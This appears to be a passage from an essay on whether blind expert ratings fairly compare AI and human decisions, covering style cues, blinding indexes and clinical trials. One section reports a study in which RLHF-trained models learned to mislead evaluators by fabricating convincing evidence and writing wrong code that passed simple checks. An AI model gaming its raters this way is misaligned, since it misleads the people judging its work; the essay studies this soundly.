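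The objection is quite strong against the experiments by Reis and colleagues, because participants got no information about the accuracy of the physician or the AI and had to rely on what they already believed. In 2024 it was reasonable to trust a chatbot less than a doctor. It is also debatable whether advice can be as empathetic when no person is behind it, and someone who thinks it can't isn't misreading the text.

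The objection is weaker against the first X-ray study, because Gaube and colleagues told physicians that both sources performed as well as experts. Radiologists who believed this had no reason to expect more errors from the AI. But they may have doubted the claim, or thought an AI's errors would be harder to predict than a colleague's.

Knowing the source could also help evaluators decide what to check. Language models sometimes invent references, so an evaluator who knows that a model wrote an answer can look them up, but in practice evaluators may not do this. Ben Shitrit and colleagues report that 65% of o1's citations did not exist, yet this had no apparent effect on physicians' satisfaction, although in the unblinded stage they knew they were using an AI. A label can also make people's judgment worse. The Debrief reports an experiment in which 433 people rated health posts with and without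 an AI label. The label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible.

Whether to hide the source depends on what the rating is for. A doctor deciding whether to act on advice should normally know where it came from. A study that measures how good an AI's decisions are should hide the source, because otherwise the evaluators' existing opinion of AI affects the result. If they mark an answer down because they expect AI to be unreliable, the study will seem to confirm that expectation and give later evaluators more reason to share it.

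Researchers could get both kinds of information by asking evaluators to record a blind rating of each answer, then rate the answer again after learning its source. For cases with an independent standard, they could also check whether the second ratings were more accurate than the first.

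## Style cues that reveal the source

Even without a label, evaluators can tell from features such as length and tone which answers came from an AI. Their opinion of AI can then affect their ratings despite the blinding.

Writing style can affect judges' ratings whether or not they recognize the source, as it would in a comparison of two doctors. Judges who can't guess the source may therefore still reward good writing instead of good decisions.

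### A fourfold difference in length

The replies in an early and much-discussed comparison differed obviously in length. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer medical answers. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered the same questions. Three health professionals compared each pair without being told the source and had to pick one. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

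The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The researchers removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" but didn't change the length. They report no test of whether the evaluators, who were also coauthors, could guess the source. After a few pairs, the evaluators could easily have suspected that the long replies came from the chatbot.

Ayers and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's lead shrank against longer physician replies. Its win rate fell to 71.4% against physician replies of above-median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter, so length, or something that goes with it, probably explains part of the lead. But this check doesn't show what would happen at equal length, because a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168.

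Longer replies can also be more useful. One person had splashed bleach in an eye. The physician wrote that the person would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye, said to do it for at least 15 minutes, and listed symptoms that needed urgent attention. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, perhaps because of its instructions.

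In another case, someone had hit their head on a metal bar. The evaluators gave the physician's reply a higher average score for information quality (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33 for the chatbot's), yet all three preferred the chatbot's reply overall, presumably because they rated it twice as high for empathy. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on whether the study is meant to measure bedside manner as well as medical advice.

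A similar length gap didn't help ChatGPT in a German study. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to an advice service at Hannover Medical School. The physicians' answers were typically 77 words long and ChatGPT's were 186. All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers overall.

The blinding in Hannover failed almost completely, since each evaluator correctly identified at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers. The evaluators also found factual errors more often in those answers, so their preference for the human answers may have been justified. But people who know which answer came from a chatbot may look harder for mistakes in it. The human answers were also stronger than those on Reddit, because a senior physician had checked each one before the service sent it.

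### Readers who know how chatbots write

People can recognise AI-generated text even when it is as long as the human-written version. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, an AI model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

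Four people who never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, read the first 60 articles. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human articles as AI, which is close to random guessing. Five people who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback. Across all 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong only once.

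Individual results are more relevant to source-blind judging than the majority verdict, because each evaluator gives a separate rating and one who recognises the AI can bias the average. One of the five readers took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. This reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, and none of those it wrote with instructions to avoid detection. The other four caught at least 87% of the articles written with those instructions.

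Russell and colleagues studied only five frequent users, and recruited four of them because the first had done so well. Their articles also gave readers hundreds of words. A list of five diagnoses contains far fewer clues, which may be why the Boston evaluators usually answered "can't tell". Still, a doctor who drafts letters with a chatbot every day may recognise its prose much more readily than a colleague who doesn't. Researchers should therefore ask evaluators about their chatbot use as well as their specialty.

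### From vocabulary to typing errors

The frequent users in Russell's study mentioned vocabulary more than any other clue, in 53% of their explanations. They had learned that models overuse particular words, such as "crucial" and "testament", while inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word. Names were also a clue, since 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah.

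Sentence structure came up in 36% of explanations. The readers noticed constructions such as "not only... but also", lists of exactly three things, and vaguely optimistic endings. A person might use any of these once, but they become a clue when they recur across answers.

Headings and lists are easier cues to spot. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* describes chatbot replies as detailed lists combined with explanations, often ranking possible causes from most to least likely. Physicians' first replies were often a series of questions. Removing the bullet points would not hide this difference, because the physicians were taking a history while the chatbots were already giving answers.

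The tone differs too. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* used online participants to repeat the comparison by Ayers and colleagues, and found that the chatbot's replies validated the patient's feelings more and gave more praise for seeking help. They were also less directive and seemed less hurried.

Readers can take a lack of typing errors as a sign of either AI or human writing. In Russell's study, frequent AI users treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI, while inexperienced readers thought humans were more likely to write correctly. Researchers can remove this clue fairly safely by correcting spelling in both the human and AI texts, unless careful writing is part of what they want to measure.

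Response speed can reveal the source only when evaluators interact with it directly. In one study, lawyers took days or weeks to provide a paragraph that a chatbot produced almost at once, but participants saw only the finished text. In live play or conversation, researchers have to control the timing, as Eisma and colleagues did by delaying every chess move to about ten seconds.

### Recognised for being better?

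Unusually good work can also reveal a machine. Full-strength Stockfish was recognizable partly because it played better than any human could, and no change of format would have hidden that. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that something similar may happen with moral reasoning.

Researchers showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by a class of 68 undergraduates. They limited the length of GPT-4's passages, corrected the grammar in both sets, and removed phrases such as "In my opinion".

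Participants first compared the passages without knowing that an AI had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's higher on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested a machine. The question may have discouraged that answer, because the named options were all groups of students. Once participants learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, they identified that passage about 71% of the time.

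People may be able to recognise an AI when asked afterwards, even if they did not while rating, so their guesses can overstate how much leakage affected the ratings. This problem matters less in most expert studies, where evaluators know from the start that some answers come from an AI.

The results count slightly against the plausible idea that participants recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its passages. Participants preferred GPT-4's passages more strongly when the act was a serious wrong, such as an assault, than when it merely broke a convention. If they had relied on quality, they should have found GPT-4 easier to identify on the serious wrongs, but they were correct about 70% of the time on those acts and 73% on the breaches of convention. This is weak evidence because there were only five acts of each kind.

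Participants also had more ordinary clues, such as length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, and 70% of participants said the two sources differed in length. The same share mentioned word choice. But people's reports of what they noticed aren't always reliable, since 37% also mentioned grammar, which the researchers had corrected.

### When style changes ratings without recognition

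Comparing answers from a single source can reveal style effects, because the source doesn't vary. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, people were more satisfied with clinicians' replies when these were longer (a standardised coefficient of 0.23). Length made no significant difference to satisfaction with the AI's replies, which were nearly six times as long on average. Extra length may help only when a reply is too short. The longer clinician replies probably also contained more information, so style probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

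People don't always prefer longer answers. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public advice on 18 problems in UK law. GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice (7.23 versus 6.74 on a nine-point scale). The difference was smaller in a second experiment (7.08 versus 6.82).

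GPT-4o's answers were harder to read than the lawyers', scoring 72 against 57 on Lix, a measure based on sentence length and the share of long words. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have confused complexity with quality. In one case, a council had objected to the colour and material of a fence. GPT-4o cited several sections of planning law and advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that the usual rules limit only a fence's height, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas. The study did not check whether the advice was accurate, but the lawyer's answer would probably have been more useful to the owner.

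Another 110 people tried to identify the source of each answer. If you picked one lawyer's answer and one of GPT-4o's at random, a participant would judge the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The answers therefore revealed their source only weakly, and this probably didn't create GPT-4o's lead. A separate group that saw the true labels was more willing to act on the advice than the blind group was, by 0.56 points for the lawyers' advice but only 0.19 points for GPT-4o's. Recognising the source should therefore have favoured the lawyers.

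### Reading the blinding index

Bang's blinding index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. The chess experiment had no "don't know" option, so the index for the human opponent is (34 − 14) ÷ 48, or 0.42. The other three indexes use the same formula.

| Opponent | Correct guesses | Incorrect guesses | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 | 0.50 |
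| Human | 34 | 14 | 0.42 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | −0.38 |

Even if the games were independent, each index would have a margin of error of roughly 0.25, so the result for weakened Stockfish could be due to chance.

Maia's negative index means that players were wrong more often than right, not that the blinding was better than perfect. Most players had formed a mistaken opinion about who they were facing. In a study of quality, evaluators who made the same mistake and favoured humans would have rated Maia too highly. A strongly negative index is therefore a warning too, because evaluators are rating under a label they supplied themselves.

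A positive index can also be misleading on its own. Players called Maia human almost as often as they did the actual human, so the human's index of 0.42 does not by itself show that blinding failed. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recommend also looking at the sum of the two groups' indices, which can range from −2 to 2. The sum is about 0.04 for the human and Maia, which means players could barely tell them apart, and 0.92 for the human and full-strength Stockfish.

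Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give a more extreme example from a trial of acupuncture. All 42 patients who received the real treatment guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, so the sum of the two groups' indices is only 0.19. Nearly all the patients believed they had received real acupuncture whichever treatment they got, so they hadn't seen through the blinding. Similarly, researchers who report guesses only for the AI's answers can't tell whether evaluators recognised the AI or tended to answer "AI" whatever they read.

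The index also depends heavily on who the evaluators are. For the first batch of AI articles in the study by Russell and colleagues, it was about 0.85 for the frequent chatbot users and 0.13 for the other readers.

### What a correct guess can mean

In *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (2007), the clinical epidemiologist David Sackett cites reviews in which only 2% and 8% of blinded medical trials had tested their blinding. Those tests found that blinding had succeeded half the time or less. Sackett still opposed such tests because he thought people's guesses about which treatment was given could reflect something other than failed concealment.

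Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, describe a trial of two drugs for preventing strokes, aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. The clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they guessed that patients who did well had taken it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective. The clinicians' guesses were based on how the patients were doing and what they expected of the drugs, not on knowing who had received which one.

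Evaluators of AI can guess the same way. Suppose an evaluator thinks AI gives better advice than doctors and attributes the best answers to it. If the AI's answers are better, the guesses will be right and the index will be positive, even though the wording didn't reveal the source. An evaluator who expects doctors to be better will then guess wrong, as the internists who read CaBot's texts may have done. The index combines recognition with opinions about quality, so a high value doesn't prove that style revealed the source.

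Webster and colleagues accept that guesses are ambiguous but think they are worth collecting because they show whether expectations could have affected the results. They compare two imaginary patients who correctly guess that they are taking a real antidepressant. One has noticed a dry mouth, a side effect, and expects to improve. The other already feels much better. The first patient's expectation could bias the trial, while the second patient's improvement may just mean that the drug works.

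They therefore recommend asking people why they guessed as they did. In a study of AI, a judge who answers "it used the word 'crucial'" is like a patient who guessed from a dry mouth, and one who answers "it noticed the drug interaction" is like a patient who guessed from their recovery. Asking should help, but such explanations can be wrong, as they were for the participants who mentioned corrected grammar.

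Another check would be to show the answers to frequent chatbot users with no medical training. They couldn't judge the treatments well, so if they identified the source, the wording or layout would be the likely reason. They might notice clues that the doctors had missed, so this would show the most that the style could reveal, which may be more than it revealed to the doctors.

### Hiding the style without hiding the quality

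A fixed template puts the AI's and the doctors' decisions under the same headings. It works best when the decision can be separated from the prose, as with a prescription or a list of diagnoses. But it can remove the reasons for a plan, the order in which a doctor would carry it out, and the explanation that would persuade a patient to follow it. A template also can't hide an unusual decision, such as a much longer list of tests than most doctors would order.

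Matching the answers' lengths removes an obvious clue and limits the reward for writing more, though the frequent users in Russell's study could still identify AI articles of similar length. Cutting the longer answer afterwards can remove important information. The physician's reply about the bleach was about 30 words long, and a chatbot reply cut to that length might have lost the instruction to rinse for 15 minutes. Giving both sides the same limit before they write is fairer because each side decides what to leave out.

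Schneiders and colleagues chose not to match the lawyers' and chatbots' advice for length or complexity, because they thought this would distort the advice each normally gives. That is a good reason when studying which advice people will follow in practice, but a weaker one when studying whose advice is sounder, since a client could ask either source to be brief.

Rewriting the answers changes more of their style, but it has to be done to both the human and the AI answers. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased, a majority of the frequent users still identified each of the 30 as AI-written. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% for the original articles, perhaps because the paraphrasing had added more of it. If a model also rewrites the human answers, as in the dermatology study by Sengupta and Panda, they should pick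 up the same vocabulary and become harder to tell apart from the AI's.

The model may improve an answer while rewriting it. If it untangles a doctor's confusing sentence or makes a vague instruction precise, evaluators will rate a better answer than the doctor gave. It may also delete a "probably" that the doctor meant. Checking each rewrite against the original can catch changes of fact. But even a faithful rewrite removes differences in clarity, which are part of an answer's quality because patients can misunderstand unclear instructions.

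Statistical adjustment leaves the answers unchanged and estimates how they would have scored if their style had been the same. Salinas and colleagues did this for the law professors. It is difficult when the two sides' styles hardly overlap. Ayers and colleagues had few physician replies near 200 words, so any estimate at that length would be mostly extrapolation. The results on patient messages also suggest that a single correction for length would be wrong, since length seemed to matter for the clinicians' short replies but not for the AI's long ones.

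Adjusting scores for length can also remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer. Suppose good doctors add a 40-word warning about side effects, which earns half a point. If longer answers tend to contain the warning, the analysis may attribute the half point to length, and the doctors would get little or no credit for the warning.

Researchers can also analyse ratings by guessed source. Webster and colleagues describe a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help with colds, but the pills tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet. Vitamin C made no difference among participants who hadn't worked out which they were taking. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* similarly proposes comparing people who held the same belief about their treatment. In a study of AI, researchers would compare the AI's answers with human ones, first among answers that evaluators thought were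 human and then among those they attributed to the AI.

This analysis would hold the evaluators' beliefs constant, and those beliefs do seem to matter. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. But evaluators may base their guesses on quality. Suppose 80 of 100 AI answers and 50 of 100 human answers are good, and evaluators attribute every good answer to a human and every bad one to the AI. All the answers attributed to humans would then be good and all those attributed to the AI would be bad, whichever source they came from. The analysis would find no difference between the sources, although the AI was better by 30 percentage points. It is safe only when guesses depend on something unrelated to quality, as the taste of the pills probably was.

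It may be better to vary the style at random, as label experiments vary the label. Researchers could prepare a brief and a full version of every answer, human and AI, with the same recommendations in both, and show each evaluator only one version. They could then compare ratings between versions to measure the effect of the extra wording, and compare human and AI answers within each version to see whose recommendations evaluators preferred. This would need about twice as many ratings, and an expert would have to confirm that the brief version hadn't left out anything important.

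## Whether blind ratings predict correctness and outcomes

Researchers usually collect blind ratings because they want to know whether a decision was right or would have helped someone. In a few fields they can check this quickly. Chess engines can score moves, and the MYCIN team could compare each prescription with the organism the laboratory later found. In most professional work, someone has to carry out the decision and wait to see what happens.

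The decisions that evaluators preferred sometimes turn out no better than the others. This has three main explanations. The evaluators may have misjudged the information in front of them. The case summary or written answer may have left out something important. Or the preferred decisions may have been better, but the outcome depended on so many other things that the study couldn't detect the difference.

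### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

Evaluators may change their preferences when they have to act on them. Chris McIntosh and colleagues tested this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto with a program that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. For each new patient, the program found the most similar cases among 99 men the hospital had already treated and used their plans to make a new one. According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an announcement by the hospital's parent organisation, oncologists chose between the program's plan and a human specialist's plan for each patient without knowing which was which.

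For 50 patients this was only a simulation, because their treatment was already over. Another 50 were about to start treatment, so the oncologist's choice decided which plan they received. The acceptability figures in this table come from Bassett (2021), in *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?*

| | Simulation | Before real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Program's plan was acceptable | 92% | 86% |
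| Oncologist chose the program's plan | 83% | 61% |

The program's win rate fell by 22 points, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points because each phase had only about 50 patients. The fall is probably real, but it could be small. The fall in acceptability is only three patients and could easily be chance. The oncologists still approved of most of the program's plans but became less likely to prefer them, and a study that measured only acceptability could have missed the change.

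One explanation, from Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), is that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to choosing the kind they had used before. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, since doctors know how earlier patients did on the familiar kind of plan. But if the program's plans looked unfamiliar, some oncologists may also have recognised them, and a distrust of machines would matter more when treating a real patient. The two phases also involved different patients, though they were similar in age and disease.

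The second set of choices isn't necessarily more reliable because the oncologists had more at stake, since high stakes can make people conservative as well as careful. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review article, describes the program's plans as quantitatively superior. If that is right, the oncologists' caution sometimes led them to choose the worse plan. Purdie, however, called the two kinds of plan different but equivalent in quality. He and McIntosh receive royalties from a company that sells the technology, though that gives them no obvious reason to stress the fall. Neither set of choices shows which plans controlled the cancer better or caused fewer side effects, and it can take years to find out.

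### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Reviewers of a research proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked such guesses by having people run the experiments. In an earlier study, experts had blindly scored ideas for research on language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts scored the AI's ideas higher.

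For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing who came up with each idea. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
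|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

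One project can fail through bad luck even if its first reviewers judged the idea well, but good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over 24 projects. The reviewers' average prediction of effectiveness was almost exactly right for the human ideas and nearly two points too high for the AI's. They were also poor at picking out which ideas would do well. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores given before and after the projects were carried out, and a moderately negative one for excitement about the AI's ideas.

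One cause was that proposals contain no results, so some reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." But reviewers who saw the finished projects also complained about problems that the first reviewers could have spotted in the proposals and seem to have overlooked, such as a lack of comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

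Some of the projects also differed from the proposals that reviewers had scored. The AI often proposed having native speakers or other experts assess the results, which was too slow and expensive. In six AI projects and no human ones, the researchers used automated scoring instead. A reviewer had praised one of these ideas for its planned study with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no manual evaluation. Leaving out these six projects did not change the main result.

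The researchers who worked on AI ideas also spent less time on them (an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group), but reviewers found the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the final scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current systems. The study is more useful as a warning about evaluators, who overrated ideas from one source but not the other even though they didn't know the source.

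### Wrong answers that evaluators approve

An AI's answers may be especially likely to fool evaluators if its developers trained it to win people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, developers build a "reward model" that predicts human ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. If raters approve of some wrong answers, the language model may learn to produce more of them.

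Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether blind ratings predict correctness on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would probably have taken about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Nobody told the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

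The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one built for that task and one based on general human preferences.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

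The share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval rates would have concluded that the model had improved.

In the reading task, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which were also few and simple. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but an evaluator could easily see its error.

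In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. In these conditions, the language model could learn to be persuasive but hardly to be correct.

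Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The short passages therefore explain much of the difference, but not all. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short.

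According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true, but developers would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The study is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

The study by Wen and colleagues is still decent evidence about evaluators, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human part of the experiment. Regardless of why the model wrote persuasive wrong answers, people approved more of them, even though they didn't know which version of the model had written them. Specialists with more time might have done much better, but the study can't show how much better because Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit.

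### Better-rated care in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides the best opportunity so far to compare blind ratings with patient outcomes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reviews the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds, but the officer makes every decision. The studies at Penda therefore compare clinicians who have AI help with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing clinicians with AI alone.

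Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report the first study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. Unlike the officers, the physicians didn't know who had the tool, or even that the study concerned AI.

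The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. They agreed with each other only modestly, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, not much higher than MYCIN's 0.18. Random disagreement of this kind would normally make a real difference harder to find, so it doesn't explain the lower error rates in the AI group.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

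The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the phone said they felt better. This contrast is more surprising than the lack of a significant difference. The physicians may have been too strict, but many coughs and fevers also go away within eight days whatever the treatment, and an unnecessary antibiotic is an error even if the patient recovers.

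The physicians could also have been rating the notes more than the care. They saw only what the officer had written, and AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. An officer who asked about vomiting but didn't write down the answer would look careless. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in taking the patient's history, where this problem should be greatest. The fall in wrong prescriptions is harder to explain this way, although a fuller note can make a prescription look better justified.

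Two OpenAI models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did (about 20%, against 13%). Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already assessed the officers' notes during the visit. Officers who changed a note until the signal turned green may have been learning to write notes that OpenAI's models rate highly.

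### A randomised trial with the same result

A largely different team then ran a trial at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

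The blinding was better than in most studies of this kind. The patients didn't know which group they were in, and neither did the assistants who phoned them afterwards. Six Kenyan family physicians decided what counted as a treatment failure, using summaries that didn't show whether the officer had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

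The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred the AI group's. That group's odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The paper describes hiding the officer's group for decisions about treatment failure, but doesn't state whether the group was also hidden for this review. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on these ratings. They have the same weakness as the first study's ratings, because better notes can make decisions look better.

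More direct checks on the decisions found no such improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group received correct antibiotic treatment, which meant no antibiotics if none were needed. The comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

Officers also often failed to act on the tool's advice. The physicians judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only about 20% of them and ignored 23%. A blind rating of the alerts would have been excellent, but the alerts that officers ignored couldn't help patients.

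### How much an outcome can hide

Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the tool prevented 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, as the first study suggested, and one diagnostic error in 20 led to treatment failure, the AI group of about 4,700 patients would have had about 13 fewer failures. But with roughly 90 failures in each group, chance alone typically changes the difference by about 13 in either direction.

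A standard formula gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, and they aimed for 9,000 in total to allow for dropouts and for similarities between patients seen by the same officer. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 per group, even without those allowances. The researchers considered extending the trial to look for an effect on deaths and hospital admissions, but calculations showed that this could take more than 100,000 patients.

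The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but the physicians may still have been right about which decisions were better. The benefit may have been too small or too slow to affect many patients within two weeks.

Researchers could separate the explanations with a few additions to such a study. They could give a second panel the same notes and much more time, to look for mistakes by the evaluators. They could also have an observer sit in on some visits and record what the officer asked and examined, to find out what the notes left out. If the officers with the tool asked no more questions but wrote more down, the ratings would have measured the notes. Only a larger trial or a more common outcome would solve the problem of noise.

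### Good decisions with bad results

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be a poor guide to whether a single decision was right. Suppose one treatment cures 90% of patients and another cures 80%, and one patient receives each. In 74% of such pairs, both patients recover or neither does, so the outcome doesn't favour either treatment. In 18%, only the patient on the better treatment recovers, and in 8%, only the patient on the worse one does. When the results differ, they favour the worse treatment almost a third of the time. An expert who knows the evidence on both treatments would judge better by ignoring these two patients' results.

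Luck affects outcomes, which is a strong reason not to mark an evaluator wrong just because a decision they approved ended badly. But luck averages out, so it is a much weaker defence of a panel whose preferred decisions do no better than the others across thousands of cases.

More cases don't help if the outcome measures the wrong thing. Penda's follow-up calls also asked patients whether they had gone elsewhere for care, a possible sign that the first visit had failed. Patients whose medicines the physicians had rated inappropriate were less likely to have gone elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not they needed it. An officer could therefore do better on this measure by prescribing inappropriate medicines, so the blind ratings were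 probably the better guide.

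## Whether indistinguishability is the right standard

Even perfectly reliable ratings wouldn't settle how good an AI's decisions need to be. Researchers and legal scholars have proposed three standards. An AI is indistinguishable from experts if evaluators can't tell its decisions from theirs better than by chance. It is non-inferior if its decisions are not worse than theirs by more than a margin fixed in advance. It is correct if its decisions match an independent reference, such as a confirmed diagnosis.

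An AI can meet any of these standards and fail another. Maia, a chess engine trained to imitate weak amateurs, passed for human about as often as a real person did. But it plays at about the level of those amateurs, so a strong engine would mark many of its moves as mistakes.

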